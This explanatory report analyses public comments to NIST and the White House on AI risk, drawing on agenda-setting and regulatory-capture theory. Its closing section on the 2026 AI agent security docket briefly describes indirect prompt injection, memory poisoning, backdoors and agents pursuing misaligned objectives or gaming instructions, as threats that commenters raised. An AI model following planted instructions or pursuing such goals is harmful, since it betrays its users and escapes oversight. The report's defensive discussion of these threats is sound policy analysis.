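# What industry comments to standards bodies reveal about how the AI risk agenda is set

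## How comment dockets work and what agenda setting means

Governments that want to regulate, test or describe artificial intelligence usually start by asking outsiders for their views. In the United States, agencies commonly do this through a request for information (RFI), a notice in which the agency asks the public questions before drafting any rule or guidance. The notice and the comments go into a public file called a docket. Anyone can comment, and AI companies and their trade associations often do.

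That habit has added to a suspicion that the firms building AI systems also decide, through their comments, which dangers of those systems the government looks for. Others argue that these firms know things about their products that no official knows, and that an agency that didn't ask them would write bad tests. Both sides can cite the same letters. To judge between them, it helps to know what a comment is, who receives it, and what the recipient is required to do with it, which is often nothing.

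### From notice to guidance

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department, followed the usual sequence in its work on AI risk. In the summer of 2021 it published a request for information (RFI) in the Federal Register, the US government's daily gazette. NIST said it planned to write a framework for managing AI risks, "intended for voluntary use", and asked for information to guide the work by 19 August. Five days after the deadline, it extended the comment period with a second notice, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2021). Commenters could file on the government's website under docket number NIST-2021-0004 or by email.

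NIST also offered a template, on which it warned that it would publish every comment without edits or redactions. Customers, competitors and plaintiffs' lawyers can all read a company's letter to NIST, so it is not a reliable record of the company's private concerns.

NIST followed the RFI with a concept paper and then two drafts, inviting comments on each, and published the finished framework in January 2023. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association for technology firms, commented at every stage. Keeping that up for a year and a half is feasible for an organisation with a permanent policy staff but hard for a volunteer with a day job.

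A docket also records only the views of people who submit comments. Englander and Wang (2021) told NIST in their comment on the RFI that it needed to be "proactively reaching out" to AI safety researchers, which suggests they doubted that an open invitation would be enough.

### What the law requires, and what it doesn't

The federal law on rulemaking, set out in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, requires an agency that wants to issue a binding rule to give interested people the chance to submit data, views or arguments. The agency must then consider the relevant material and publish a concise statement of the rule's basis and purpose with the final rule. Courts can throw out a rule if the agency failed to address serious objections. The same passage of the law exempts general statements of policy and interpretative rules, and voluntary guidance of the kind NIST writes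 imposes no binding rule.

So an agency that issues an RFI owes its commenters very little. *Expanding Public Participation With the Federal Government* (2024), from EDGI, a network of researchers who track public environmental information, describes the RFI as a discretionary practice that agencies often use for non-binding policies and frameworks. *Public Engagement in Rulemaking*, from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, treats it as a supplement to formal notice and comment. On that account, the RFI exists because agencies lack information that outsiders have, which gives some support to the "useful expertise" reading of industry comments.

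RFI comments can matter just as much despite having less legal force, because they arrive before anyone has drafted anything. EDGI argues that early requests could help agencies take in suggestions they would normally ignore once a formal proposal is out. A commenter who gets a category of risk into the outline, or keeps one out, may never have to argue over its wording later.

An agency that issues a binding rule usually explains which major objections it accepted and which it rejected. It has no legal duty to do this for voluntary guidance and often doesn't, so researchers who want to trace a comment's effect have to reconstruct it from drafts, citations and interviews.

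### NIST and its much-renamed testing centre

NIST does research, develops measurement methods, runs tests and publishes voluntary guidance. It is not a regulator, so it cannot fine a company, license a model or order a product off the market. But its guidance can have legal consequences when a buyer writes it into a contract or a legislature refers to it in a law, which is one reason companies comment.

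The part of NIST that tests advanced AI has had three names in about three years. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, according to the EA Crux Project's wiki page *US AI Safety Institute*. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), a post published the next day by the advocacy group ARI. In a staff presentation that month, NIST (2025) described CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing commercial AI systems.

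The testing centre took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump's executive order renaming AI "super intelligence" across the government. *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) described NASA's rush to comply. NIST's general topic page on AI, now *Super intelligence* (NIST, 2017), carried the new label by 30 September 2026. The Associated Press was using the centre's new name by 8 November, in a story PBS News published as *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). Work from mid-2026 still carries the CAISI name.

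The centre's mandate matters more than its new name. According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre will sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. An evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves or what effects it has. The centre's evaluations are meant to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The centre is also responsible for guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation.

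That is already most of an agenda, and it existed before the centre opened its latest request for comment. If a company writes to CAISI about biological weapons and CAISI then tests for them, the letter may have had nothing to do with it. PBS News also reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, so the people reading the comments may not be the people who set the priorities.

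### Who writes the letters

Formal standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its European counterpart CEN-CENELEC, write technical standards through expert committees, with set procedures for consensus and voting. NIST staff support this work by helping industry develop voluntary standards.

An industry consortium is a group of firms that do technical or safety work together, such as the Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI developers founded. A trade association represents its members' interests to government. The ones that recur in AI dockets are ITI, BSA and TechNet. Consortia and standards bodies overlap a little, because a consortium can publish a technical specification that works like a standard without having a formal standards body's procedures.

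All of these write to NIST. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 gave the agency a list of AI assignments, and NIST asked the public for help with them. Its published list of replies includes ITI, BSA and TechNet, as well as MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, and the standards organisations IEEE and SAE International. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI each wrote under their own names. Greenpeace USA, National Nurses United and thirteen anonymous people also replied.

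A company can therefore comment several times in one docket, in its own letter and through each association it has joined, so a tally of letters may count the same company more than once.

### The main dockets

Six US dockets supply much of the evidence on AI comments, and the figures for their sizes come from different sources. In *Where are the good policy ideas?*, Imbue, an AI company that had itself commented, analysed the 2023 docket of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce Department agency. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, published the replies on the AI Action Plan. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reported the size of the docket on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) gives the dates for the newest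 docket. "Uplift" is the extra ability a person gains from using AI.

| Docket | Who asked | When | Comments | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST | 2021 | File numbers reach at least 109 | Englander and Wang's file |
| AI accountability | NTIA | 2023 | Over 1,450 | Imbue |
| Assignments under Executive Order 14110 | NIST | 2023–24 | 242 entries | NIST |
| AI Action Plan | White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | 6 February to 15 March 2025 | 10,068 | NITRD |
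| Security of AI agents | NIST (CAISI) | 2026 | More than 930 | Cybersecurity Dive |
| Draft SP 2400-801, on evaluating AI-driven uplift | NIST (CAISSI) | 24 November 2026 to 22 February 2027 | Still open | NIST |

These numbers are hard to compare. The official count for the NTIA docket was 1,476, but Imbue counted about 1,450 after removing duplicates, throwaway remarks and deleted entries. NITRD also removed duplicates and irrelevant submissions. The 242 entries in the Executive Order 14110 docket include two from the same company and a single letter from twenty states.

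A large docket can contain few comments from industry. Imbue classified 1,262 of the NTIA comments as coming from individuals, 52 from corporations and 31 from industry groups. If an agency simply counted comments, companies would have had little influence. Any influence they have must come from something else, such as the detail they can offer or the fact that a voluntary framework is useless if they decline to use it.

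The Action Plan docket is by far the largest, but the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which ran it, advises the president and is not a standards body. The office was collecting ideas for a political programme, and the White House described comments on topics from chip manufacturing to workforce training. The letters show what people wanted from federal AI policy, and only some of them address how to test a model. The docket is still relevant because, according to NIST, President Trump used the finished plan to direct CAISI, the testing centre, to collaborate with leading American developers.

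### Keeping things off the table

Agenda setting is influence over which problems and options people consider at all, as distinct from influence over the final choice. *Two Faces of Power*, by the political scientists Bachrach and Baratz (1962), is the classic statement of the idea. Many of their colleagues studied power by looking at who won disputed decisions. Bachrach and Baratz objected that this method misses every dispute that never happens, because there is no vote to study. In a passage that Salt Lake Community College's *The Nature of Political Power* reprints, they write that A also exercises power over B by working to confine public debate to "only those issues which are comparatively innocuous to A".

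A year later, *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) named this "nondecision-making" and defined it as limiting decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. For AI comments, the worry would be that companies steer NIST towards risks they can comfortably test for and away from those that would cost them money.

The idea of a nondecision is attractive but hard to apply, because an absence has many possible causes. Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, complained that the concept had never become a useful analytic tool. In particular, it lumped together issues that somebody covertly suppressed and issues that were neglected because of the system's general bias. Dockets present the same problem. If NIST asks about the security of AI agents and a bank's letter doesn't mention unemployment, that is silence, because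 the bank was answering the question. The word "omission" is better kept for a risk that a commenter left out despite having both reason and opportunity to raise it, and even an omission does not reveal a motive.

The 1963 article describes a second problem for researchers, the political scientist Carl Friedrich's "rule of anticipated reactions". A president who sends Congress only bills it already likes will have an excellent record of success but little power. A trade association that asks NIST for voluntary, flexible guidance that NIST was going to write anyway will look just as successful.

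Later work puts more weight on timing and politics. John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), argued that an issue gets its chance when a recognised problem, an available solution and a favourable political mood come together. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), described long periods of stability that end when an issue acquires a new public image or moves to a different institution. Both books offer another explanation for much of what might look like commenters' influence. For example, the stated purposes of the Action Plan RFI included making sure that "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" would not hamper private AI innovation, a goal that an executive order had set before any comments arrived.

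### Capture, with and without a culprit

Capture is a stronger charge than agenda setting, and people often use the term loosely. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define it as regulation "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the regulated industry's interests, by the intent and action of the industry itself. They argue that to prove capture, a researcher must give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong, demonstrate that policy shifted away from that interest, and provide evidence that the industry deliberately acted to bring about an appreciable part of the shift. Showing that an industry benefits from a rule is not enough. They admit that this standard may miss some real cases, but accept it because they think overdiagnosis is the more common error.

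In 1892, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer about to become attorney general, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek repeal of the law behind the new federal railroad commission, because the commission would come to take the railroads' view of things. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of regulatory capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one interested observer predicted. Similarly, a comment to NIST can show what a company wanted, but not whether the company got it.

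They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off if the regulation were scrapped or replaced, from weak capture, where special interests have reduced its benefits without eliminating them. A risk framework could have a few gaps due to industry influence and still be well worth having. They allow that unions and activists can capture regulation too, so the same concern applies to AI safety groups.

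Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, defines information capture as "the excessive use of information and related information costs" to gain control over rulemaking. She argues that because the law requires an agency to consider everything it receives, and almost nothing requires senders to be brief, well-funded groups submit large amounts of technical detail. Staff struggle to keep up, and groups with less money or expertise drop out because they can no longer follow the record. The party that remains may have worn the others down without persuading anyone.

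Unlike Carpenter and Moss, Wagner does not require bad intent. The process can tilt towards the best-resourced participants even when nobody is trying to manipulate it and officials are determined to resist. Her account applies only partly to AI. The subject is technical and the companies hold much of the data, which fits, but she built her account around binding rules, chiefly those of the Environmental Protection Agency. One of the main drivers she identifies is the duty to consider every comment, whereas NIST can set a long letter aside. Her point about exhaustion still applies, because reading and answering technical drafts takes a small charity just as much work when the result is voluntary.

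The conclusion to the Carpenter and Moss volume, on the Tobin Project's website, counts the public comment period among the defences that prevent the worst regulatory capture. An RFI also invites public comment, but it doesn't carry the same legal duty.

### What would count as evidence

The claim that industry comments set the AI risk agenda involves three separate questions, and answering one does not settle the others. The first is which topics companies raise and which they leave out, even when the agency has given them good reason to address them. The second is whether the official texts then change in ways they would not have changed anyway. The third is whether some evaluations then get staff and funding while others do not. A company could get all the wording it wants in a framework without affecting which tests the government pays for, or it could shape the testing by deciding which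 models to hand over, even if the text stays the same.

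## What counts of themes show about industry priorities

Counting topics is the most direct way to learn what companies raise in their comments, and researchers have done this most often for the AI Action Plan docket. Several teams, often using language models, have sorted its 10,068 comments by theme since the White House published them in April 2025.

*The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper by Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), gives the fullest account. They read 45 submissions closely and had a language model label the whole docket. The 45 came from sixteen large technology companies, five smaller ones, four venture capital organisations, six industry associations, three big companies outside technology, and eleven academic, professional and advocacy bodies. The six associations were the AI Alliance, the Business Roundtable, BSA, the Chamber of Progress, the Global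 Data Alliance and the US Chamber of Commerce. ITI and TechNet weren't among the 45.

The model sorted each comment in the full docket into one of three groups (Big Tech, Small Tech or Civil Society) and assigned it up to two of six "worldviews". The examples in the table come from the letters the researchers read themselves. Some companies appear more than once because their letters fitted more than one worldview.

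| Worldview | What the model looked for | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerationist | Speed, deregulation, competitiveness | OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, venture capital firms |
| Responsible AI Advocate | Fairness, accountability, transparency | Microsoft, IBM, Intel |
| Open AI Innovator | Open-source models, shared data | Meta, IBM, US Chamber of Commerce |
| Safety Advocate | Long-term and catastrophic risks | Anthropic, Intel |
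| Public Interest AI | Rights, civil liberties, who benefits and who is left out | Electronic Frontier Foundation, Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights |
| National Security Hawk | AI as a strategic asset in global competition | Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft |

The model also filtered out 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or too vague, including a request for data centres in Utah. That left 16 comments from Big Tech, 249 from Small Tech and 9,318 from Civil Society.

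### Problems with the labels

These group totals are a poor guide to industry priorities, mainly because the researchers' prompt put every trade association in Civil Society, whatever industry it represented. The prompt also put large companies outside technology there, such as JPMorgan Chase and Boeing. BSA, which represents software companies, was therefore counted with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, so the totals can't show what trade associations prioritized.

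The counts can't show advocacy groups' priorities either, because individuals far outnumber organisations in the Civil Society group. In *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, attributed 9,313 of the 10,068 submissions to individuals. Only 755 came from everyone else, so organisations can make up at most about 8% of the group. IFP also found that around 95% of the individual submissions related to AI and copyright, so the "Civil Society" profile largely reflects people who were angry about that issue.

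A useful count would have to sort associations by whose interests they represent, because moving them all to the industry side wouldn't fix the problem. The News/Media Alliance, for example, is a trade association that represents more than 2,000 media organisations. According to Just Security, a law and policy site that compared selected submissions by hand, the Alliance complained in its letter that AI companies were training models on copyrighted material without permission.

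The Big Tech list includes Uber, Verizon and Lockheed Martin but not Apple or Nvidia. Under the prompt's rules, a letter from Nvidia would therefore have counted as Small Tech, along with letters from start-ups.

Carvão and colleagues tested their labels by comparing answers from two models, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The models agreed on the group about 99% of the time and on the worldview about 85% of the time. The 99% is less impressive than it looks because about 97% of the retained comments ended up in Civil Society. Two models assigning group labels at random in those proportions would agree on roughly 95% of comments.

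With 85% agreement, the two models disagreed on about one comment in seven, and the paper doesn't explain whether a match required one label or both. Two models can also make the same mistake. The researchers corrected a few errors by hand but reported no systematic comparison with human readers. After comparing the models, they also seem to have revised the prompt to deal with overlapping categories, so the 85% may not apply to the final labels.

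The final prompt told the model to choose "National Security Hawk" whenever a comment emphasised American AI leadership in the context of international competition or the national interest. This rule matters a lot for this docket because the White House had asked for policies to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance", according to NITRD's summary of the request. A company could therefore be labelled a hawk for repeating the request's language in its opening paragraph out of courtesy.

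The same prompt listed "maintain global dominance" and "compete with China" as typical Accelerationist phrases, so a single sentence could fit two labels. It also ruled out the Responsible AI label for comments about American leadership that discussed risk governance, unless they clearly focused on fairness or ethics. The number of hawks counted in this docket therefore depends partly on how the researchers wrote their rules.

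Researchers disagreed about which comments to count. Carvão and colleagues discarded 485. IFP judged that over 90% of the individual submissions, which would be more than 8,000, were extremely short, non-substantive and negative. It took its policy ideas from 721 submissions by organisations. Few of the disputed comments came from companies, so the disagreement matters little for a study of industry, but it shows how much these results depend on the instructions.

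Carvão has since made a similar point about such tools in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026), which warns that commercial language models give different results across prompts and models, and that their built-in value judgements are rarely visible. The comments and the 2025 labels are public, so somebody could easily rerun the analysis with newer models and a separate category for associations.

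The findings about industry survive most of these problems, because they rest mainly on the letters that the researchers read for themselves.

### What companies asked for

Carvão and colleagues found a common set of requests in the industry letters. Companies wanted the government to protect America's lead in AI, expand the power supply and other infrastructure, stop states from writing their own AI rules, and rely on voluntary standards.

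Companies that agreed on little else all raised energy in their letters. Amazon wanted more investment in power generation and transmission. Anthropic expected training a single leading model to take about five gigawatts by 2027. Just Security reports that the company proposed a national target of 50 additional gigawatts for the AI industry by then. OpenAI proposed special zones with fewer barriers to building data centres and power lines.

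Google, Meta, OpenAI, the Business Roundtable and the venture capital firms all asked for federal preemption, meaning that national rules would override state ones. Carvão and colleagues suggest that big companies want to operate at scale under one set of rules, while investors worry that start-ups can't afford to comply with fifty. The Electronic Frontier Foundation viewed the states more favorably, pointing out that their legislatures had begun to address fairness.

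Requests for preemption and deregulation often appear together, but they are not quite the same. The Business Roundtable asked for a federal AI law that would protect consumers as well as override state laws, and Google wanted a national approach to privacy. A company can prefer one moderately strict federal law to many looser state ones, and a label such as "deregulation" doesn't capture that preference.

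The letters on standards were closest to NIST's own work. Microsoft wanted the government to fund NIST properly. IBM preferred voluntary impact assessments to mandatory third-party audits, and BSA asked for one harmonised standard. Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, pointed out that its adoption of the AI Risk Management Framework was NIST's first industry case study. A company that has used the framework can tell NIST where it fails, but companies also find voluntary standards much less burdensome than audits.

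Other researchers found much the same priorities using different methods. IFP used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from the organisations' submissions and tagged each with one or more of 20 topics. Industry associations, which IFP treated as a separate category, leaned more towards infrastructure and deregulation than other organisations did. Frontier developers, the companies building the most capable models, leaned towards infrastructure, deregulation and global engagement, and away from ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks.

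Across all types of organisation, IFP counted 1,129 recommendations on infrastructure and 605 on gathering evidence of risks. Counting recommendations introduces bias, because it gives a letter with thirty requests more weight than a letter with one and leaves out concerns raised without a proposal.

*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) used topic modelling, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. The method doesn't require anyone to define worldviews in advance, so it avoids the problems with the Harvard prompt. The paper found that individuals wrote mostly about how AI would affect people's lives, while other commenters were more concerned with AI development. It also found that the finished Action Plan mostly reflected private-sector topics, but this resemblance can't show who influenced whom.

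The three teams used such different methods that the broad pattern they agree on is unlikely to come from one badly written prompt. But they all analyzed the same letters to the White House, so their agreement doesn't show that companies write this way everywhere.

IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance specialists, analysed 755 comments from organisations. Some fully supported the administration's focus on innovation, while others wanted more guardrails. Many wanted a risk-based framework with protections for high-risk uses, often building on NIST's work. Even organisations that favoured lighter rules saw some need for guardrails. Because IAPP combined companies with universities, charities and local governments, its results can't show how far businesses themselves were split, and the close readings are better evidence on that question.

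### Where the companies disagree

Carvão and colleagues found that frontier labs and internet platforms had different priorities from older suppliers of business technology. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon stressed speed and warned about rules that would slow them down. Microsoft, IBM and Intel also wanted restraint from regulators, but they argued that customers won't adopt AI unless they trust it, and they wrote at length about documentation and transparency. This probably has something to do with their customers, since a hospital or bank buying an AI system will want paperwork whether or not a regulator demands it.

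The venture capital firms were the most hostile to regulation. True Ventures called algorithmic impact assessments a "gut punch to startups" and opposed making developers pay for harms that others cause with their models. Andreessen Horowitz wanted the government to punish people who misuse AI and leave model developers alone until there was evidence of actual harm. The industry associations' comments were more like those of the established technology companies than those of the venture capital firms, which makes sense because the established companies pay membership fees to the associations.

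Safety advocacy, which the researchers defined in terms of long-term and catastrophic risk, was largely absent from the industry letters. Anthropic was the main exception. It argued that if there was evidence that AI systems posed critical national security risks, the government should require companies like itself to test for them. It also wanted to keep NIST's AI Safety Institute.

OpenAI preferred a voluntary partnership with the government, perhaps through a "reimagined" institute. Google was open to working with the government to evaluate security threats, but Just Security notes that the company opposed mandatory disclosures that might expose trade secrets.

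Carvão and colleagues also counted Intel as a safety advocate, largely because it promoted security features built into computer chips. Promoting chip security is very different from worrying about catastrophe, so Intel's inclusion suggests that there were few candidates for the category.

Other companies asked for testing, but not for that kind of safety regime. Palantir, which sells data software to governments, wanted investment in ways to check AI systems before deployment and monitor them afterwards, according to American Action Forum's *The Forthcoming Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*. The disagreement was over which risks to test for and whether the government should make testing compulsory.

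Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, a summary of their average behaviour can also easily hide an exception. IFP found that they tended to avoid the topic of evidence of risks, yet Anthropic's letter gave it a prominent place.

The companies split again over open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. Meta opposed export controls on open weights and argued that spreading American models abroad would strengthen the United States. IBM argued that outside scrutiny makes it easier to find bias and security holes. Anthropic wanted export restrictions on some model weights and tighter controls on computing hardware. OpenAI called the choice between open and closed models a false one. These positions may be sincere, but they also fit the companies' products, since Meta was releasing its weights at the time and Anthropic wasn't.

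They also disagreed about export controls on chips. Anthropic pressed for stricter rules, while Google objected that a Biden-era rule put too much of the burden on American cloud providers. The American Action Forum reports that the Software & Information Industry Association, another trade group, warned that heavy-handed controls might hurt American competitiveness more than they hurt adversaries.

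Companies disagreed about open models and compulsory testing, so the White House couldn't have satisfied everyone on those issues. That makes it less likely that "industry" as a whole wrote the Action Plan. But it does less to weaken the suspicion of industry influence on state laws and voluntary standards, where most companies wanted the same thing.

### Why so few companies mentioned discrimination

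Carvão and colleagues found that industry respondents rarely mentioned algorithmic discrimination or equity. By contrast, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights described people who had lost jobs, been refused loans or been wrongly arrested because of AI systems, and it asked for regular bias audits. A few businesses and trade groups did mention bias in their letters. IBM raised it when arguing for open models, and the Business Roundtable suggested that access to government data could make AI models less biased.

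The White House hadn't asked about fairness, so companies' silence on discrimination doesn't show that they don't care about it or hope nobody will test for it. It was also a bad time to raise the topic. IAPP notes that the finished plan called for NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk framework, and a lobbyist who expected this had good reason to write about something else, such as power lines. To judge whether companies are deliberately avoiding a topic, a researcher needs a docket in which the agency asked about it.

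The 2023 NTIA docket comes closer, because the agency asked about AI accountability under a different president. Imbue counted industry groups separately from companies and found that both generally favoured self-regulation, while non-profits and academics put more weight on enforceable legal standards. Twenty-seven of the 52 companies and 18 of the 31 industry groups mentioned NIST, and every commenter who mentioned its risk framework or a similar standard did so favourably. The preference for voluntary standards predates the Trump administration's request.

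Some of these company letters did mention bias. ADP, a payroll company, cited existing laws against discrimination while arguing that self-regulation was the best approach for now. Johnson & Johnson preferred rules that encourage companies to find and fix errors and bias over rules that punish them for finding any. These are only two letters, but both raised bias while arguing for light regulation. Imbue also complained that many corporate proposals never identified the harm they were supposed to prevent, though it was itself arguing against the "risk-based" regulation that most of the other companies wanted.

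Imbue's count also shows how keywords can mislead. Twenty companies used the exact phrase "risk-based", including Imbue, which used it to argue against the idea.

### Who answers, and what they say when asked directly

Any count of themes also depends on who submits comments. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared three government consultations on AI and found that the mix of respondents differed greatly.

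| Consultation | Comments counted | Firms and trade associations | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, open model weights (2024) | 326 | 39 (12%) | 241 (74%) |
| Australia, responsible AI (2023) | 447 | 136 (30%) | 161 (36%) |
| Colombia, AI roadmap (2024) | 73 | 18 (25%), listed as "private sector" | 1 (1%) |

Colombia gave people just over a week to respond, and more than half of the replies came from academics. Australia allowed about two months and also held roundtables and a town hall. Differences between these countries in the share of comments about a theme such as privacy would therefore partly reflect how long each consultation was open and how widely it was publicized.

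Aaronson and Moreno examined whether governments listened to the comments they received, and found little evidence of it in any of the three countries. Australia did best, with an interim report that responded to suggestions from the software company Salesforce, the Insurance Council of Australia and an anonymous individual. Because the study didn't count what companies wanted, it can't confirm or contradict the American findings on industry priorities.

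Governments have started to do this kind of counting too. According to BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation*, the Canadian government used language models under human supervision to find and summarise common themes in its recent AI consultation, where 83% of respondents were individuals. If officials rely on such summaries, a careless decision about how to classify trade associations could affect what officials think industry wants and what researchers later write about it.

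A simpler way to deal with silence is to ask everyone the same questions. The European Commission did this in 2020, when it consulted the public before proposing its AI Act. Respondents rated six concerns, including safety, fundamental rights and discriminatory outcomes, from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("very important"). They also rated the importance of six kinds of mandatory requirement, such as human oversight and record-keeping. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) analysed 505 responses from organisations in the EU, 201 of them from businesses and business associations.

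| Type of respondent | Concern about AI | Support for strict requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Other, including trade unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less worried than other respondents and wanted looser rules, which matches the American results. But their average answer on the risks was still close to "important". Tallberg and colleagues found much the same pattern when they analysed the questions one by one, including the one on discrimination. European businesses, at least, would call discrimination a concern when asked about it. Companies' silence about discrimination in the Action Plan letters is therefore weak evidence of what they believe, though it may be good evidence of what they think is worth lobbying about.

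In the European data, individual firms were somewhat less concerned about AI than business associations were, but the two wanted similarly strict rules. Technology businesses scored about 0.4 points lower on concern than other businesses, though the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold, and the two groups didn't differ measurably on regulation. The gap between businesses and everyone else was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors.

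A questionnaire's framing also affects the answers. The French aerospace company Thales complained that this one emphasized concerns more than opportunities, roughly the opposite of the tilt in the White House request. A company also risks nothing by ticking "important" a year before there is a bill to oppose. In June 2023, when the European Parliament settled its position on the AI Act, about 150 business executives signed an open letter asking for laxer rules.

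## A close reading of the 2026 docket on AI agents

The White House never asked commenters on the AI Action Plan about discrimination, so it is hard to interpret why some companies didn't mention it. NIST's docket on AI agents, NIST-2025-0035, allows a fairer test. In January 2026 CAISI, NIST's testing centre, asked the public how to secure agents, which can send emails, edit files or buy things for their users. It listed specific threats, including the possibility that an agent might pursue the wrong goal even if nobody had hacked it.

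### What NIST asked

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) gave the public two months to comment on five main questions, each with several parts. Nobody had to answer every part, and NIST marked nine as priorities for anyone short of time.

| Question | Subject | Priority parts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Threats, risks and vulnerabilities | Threats unique to agents (a); how threats change over time (d) |
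| 2 | Security practices | Controls and their maturity (a); relevant cybersecurity frameworks (e) |
| 3 | Assessing security | Methods for finding threats during development (a); how to assess a particular agent (b) |
| 4 | Limiting, modifying and monitoring deployment environments | Limits on what an agent can reach (a); changes to its surroundings and ways to undo its actions (b); monitoring (d) |
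| 5 | Other considerations, such as research needs and the role of government | None |

NIST asked about risks that come from the machine learning models inside agents. Attackers can corrupt a model's training data, plant a backdoor in the model, or feed it hostile material while it runs. A model that nobody has tampered with may also threaten security if it games its instructions or otherwise pursues "misaligned objectives", meaning goals that its developers and users didn't intend.

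The request was still narrow. NIST excluded ordinary chatbots and the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks. Misaligned objectives counted only if they threatened "confidentiality, availability, or integrity", the three properties that information security traditionally protects. The notice mentioned them only in its background section, so a policy officer who went straight to the numbered questions could have missed them.

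NIST also presented security as a way to increase the use of agents, and asked in Question 1(c) how far security threats were holding back adoption. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), NIST's own account of the replies, reports wide agreement that security concerns were a barrier. That agreement is less informative than it sounds, because NIST had asked about the barrier directly.

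### What the commenters agreed on

Most of the docket's more than 930 comments have received little attention. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a roundup for the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) counted just over 80 substantive comments. They summarised the main positions and listed which questions each of about 70 filers addressed.

Commenters raised indirect prompt injection more than any other threat. An attacker hides instructions in a web page, an email or a document, and an agent that reads the material follows them as if they came from its user. Anthropic (2026) told NIST that an agent cannot reliably tell such instructions from its user's, and that every extra tool gives attackers another way in. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) pointed out that attackers can also manipulate product listings and reviews.

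Many commenters didn't trust the model's own defences. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that the AI search company Perplexity, the security firm CrowdStrike and the Frontier Model Forum all wanted at least one fixed control outside the model. For example, a permission system could block a bank transfer regardless of the model's output. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and others cited attacks that got past existing defences more than 90% of the time.

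Anthropic agreed, writing that no model will ever resist every attack and that the limits on an agent's environment determine how much damage a successful attack does. This is a useful admission from a company that sells models. It also shifts some of the work to customers, who often decide what an agent can access.

Agents' memory was another common worry. An agent that saves false information planted by an attacker may act on it long after anyone has stopped checking the source. Anthropic described this in detail, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that BSA, the software trade association, did too. Anthropic conceded that its list of threats came from its own research and testing, not observed incidents. An outsider would have struggled to write that list, which is a reason to ask the companies.

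Groups outside industry raised some different technical problems. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that CSET and Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, both found that standards for logging what agents do are underdeveloped. Researchers at Princeton wanted protocols for testing reliability, and argued that agents in critical infrastructure need to work between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time.

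The most common request was for NIST to extend its existing frameworks. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Amazon, Microsoft, ITI and CSET all wanted agent-specific additions to documents such as the AI Risk Management Framework. BSA (2026) wanted to modernise traditional cybersecurity defences without replacing them. ACT (2026), which represents small app developers, said that a parallel framework would burden firms that have few resources. CSET is a university research centre and asked for much the same thing as Amazon, so it is hard to treat the request as purely commercial.

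Trade associations also wanted the guidance to stay voluntary and flexible. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA, 2026) asked for "flexible" approaches in a three-page letter with little about particular threats. TechNet (2026) opposed "one-size-fits-all requirements". The American Bankers Association (ABA) and the Bank Policy Institute (BPI) sent a joint letter asking for voluntary guidance that favoured no particular technology (ABA Banking Journal, *ABA, BPI urge adoption of voluntary guidance for agentic AI use*, 2026).

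NIST was always likely to grant these requests, since its notice had pointed commenters to the frameworks they asked it to extend. Friedrich's problem of anticipated reactions applies here again, because commenters may have asked for what they expected NIST to grant. NIST's agreement would therefore not show that they had influenced it.

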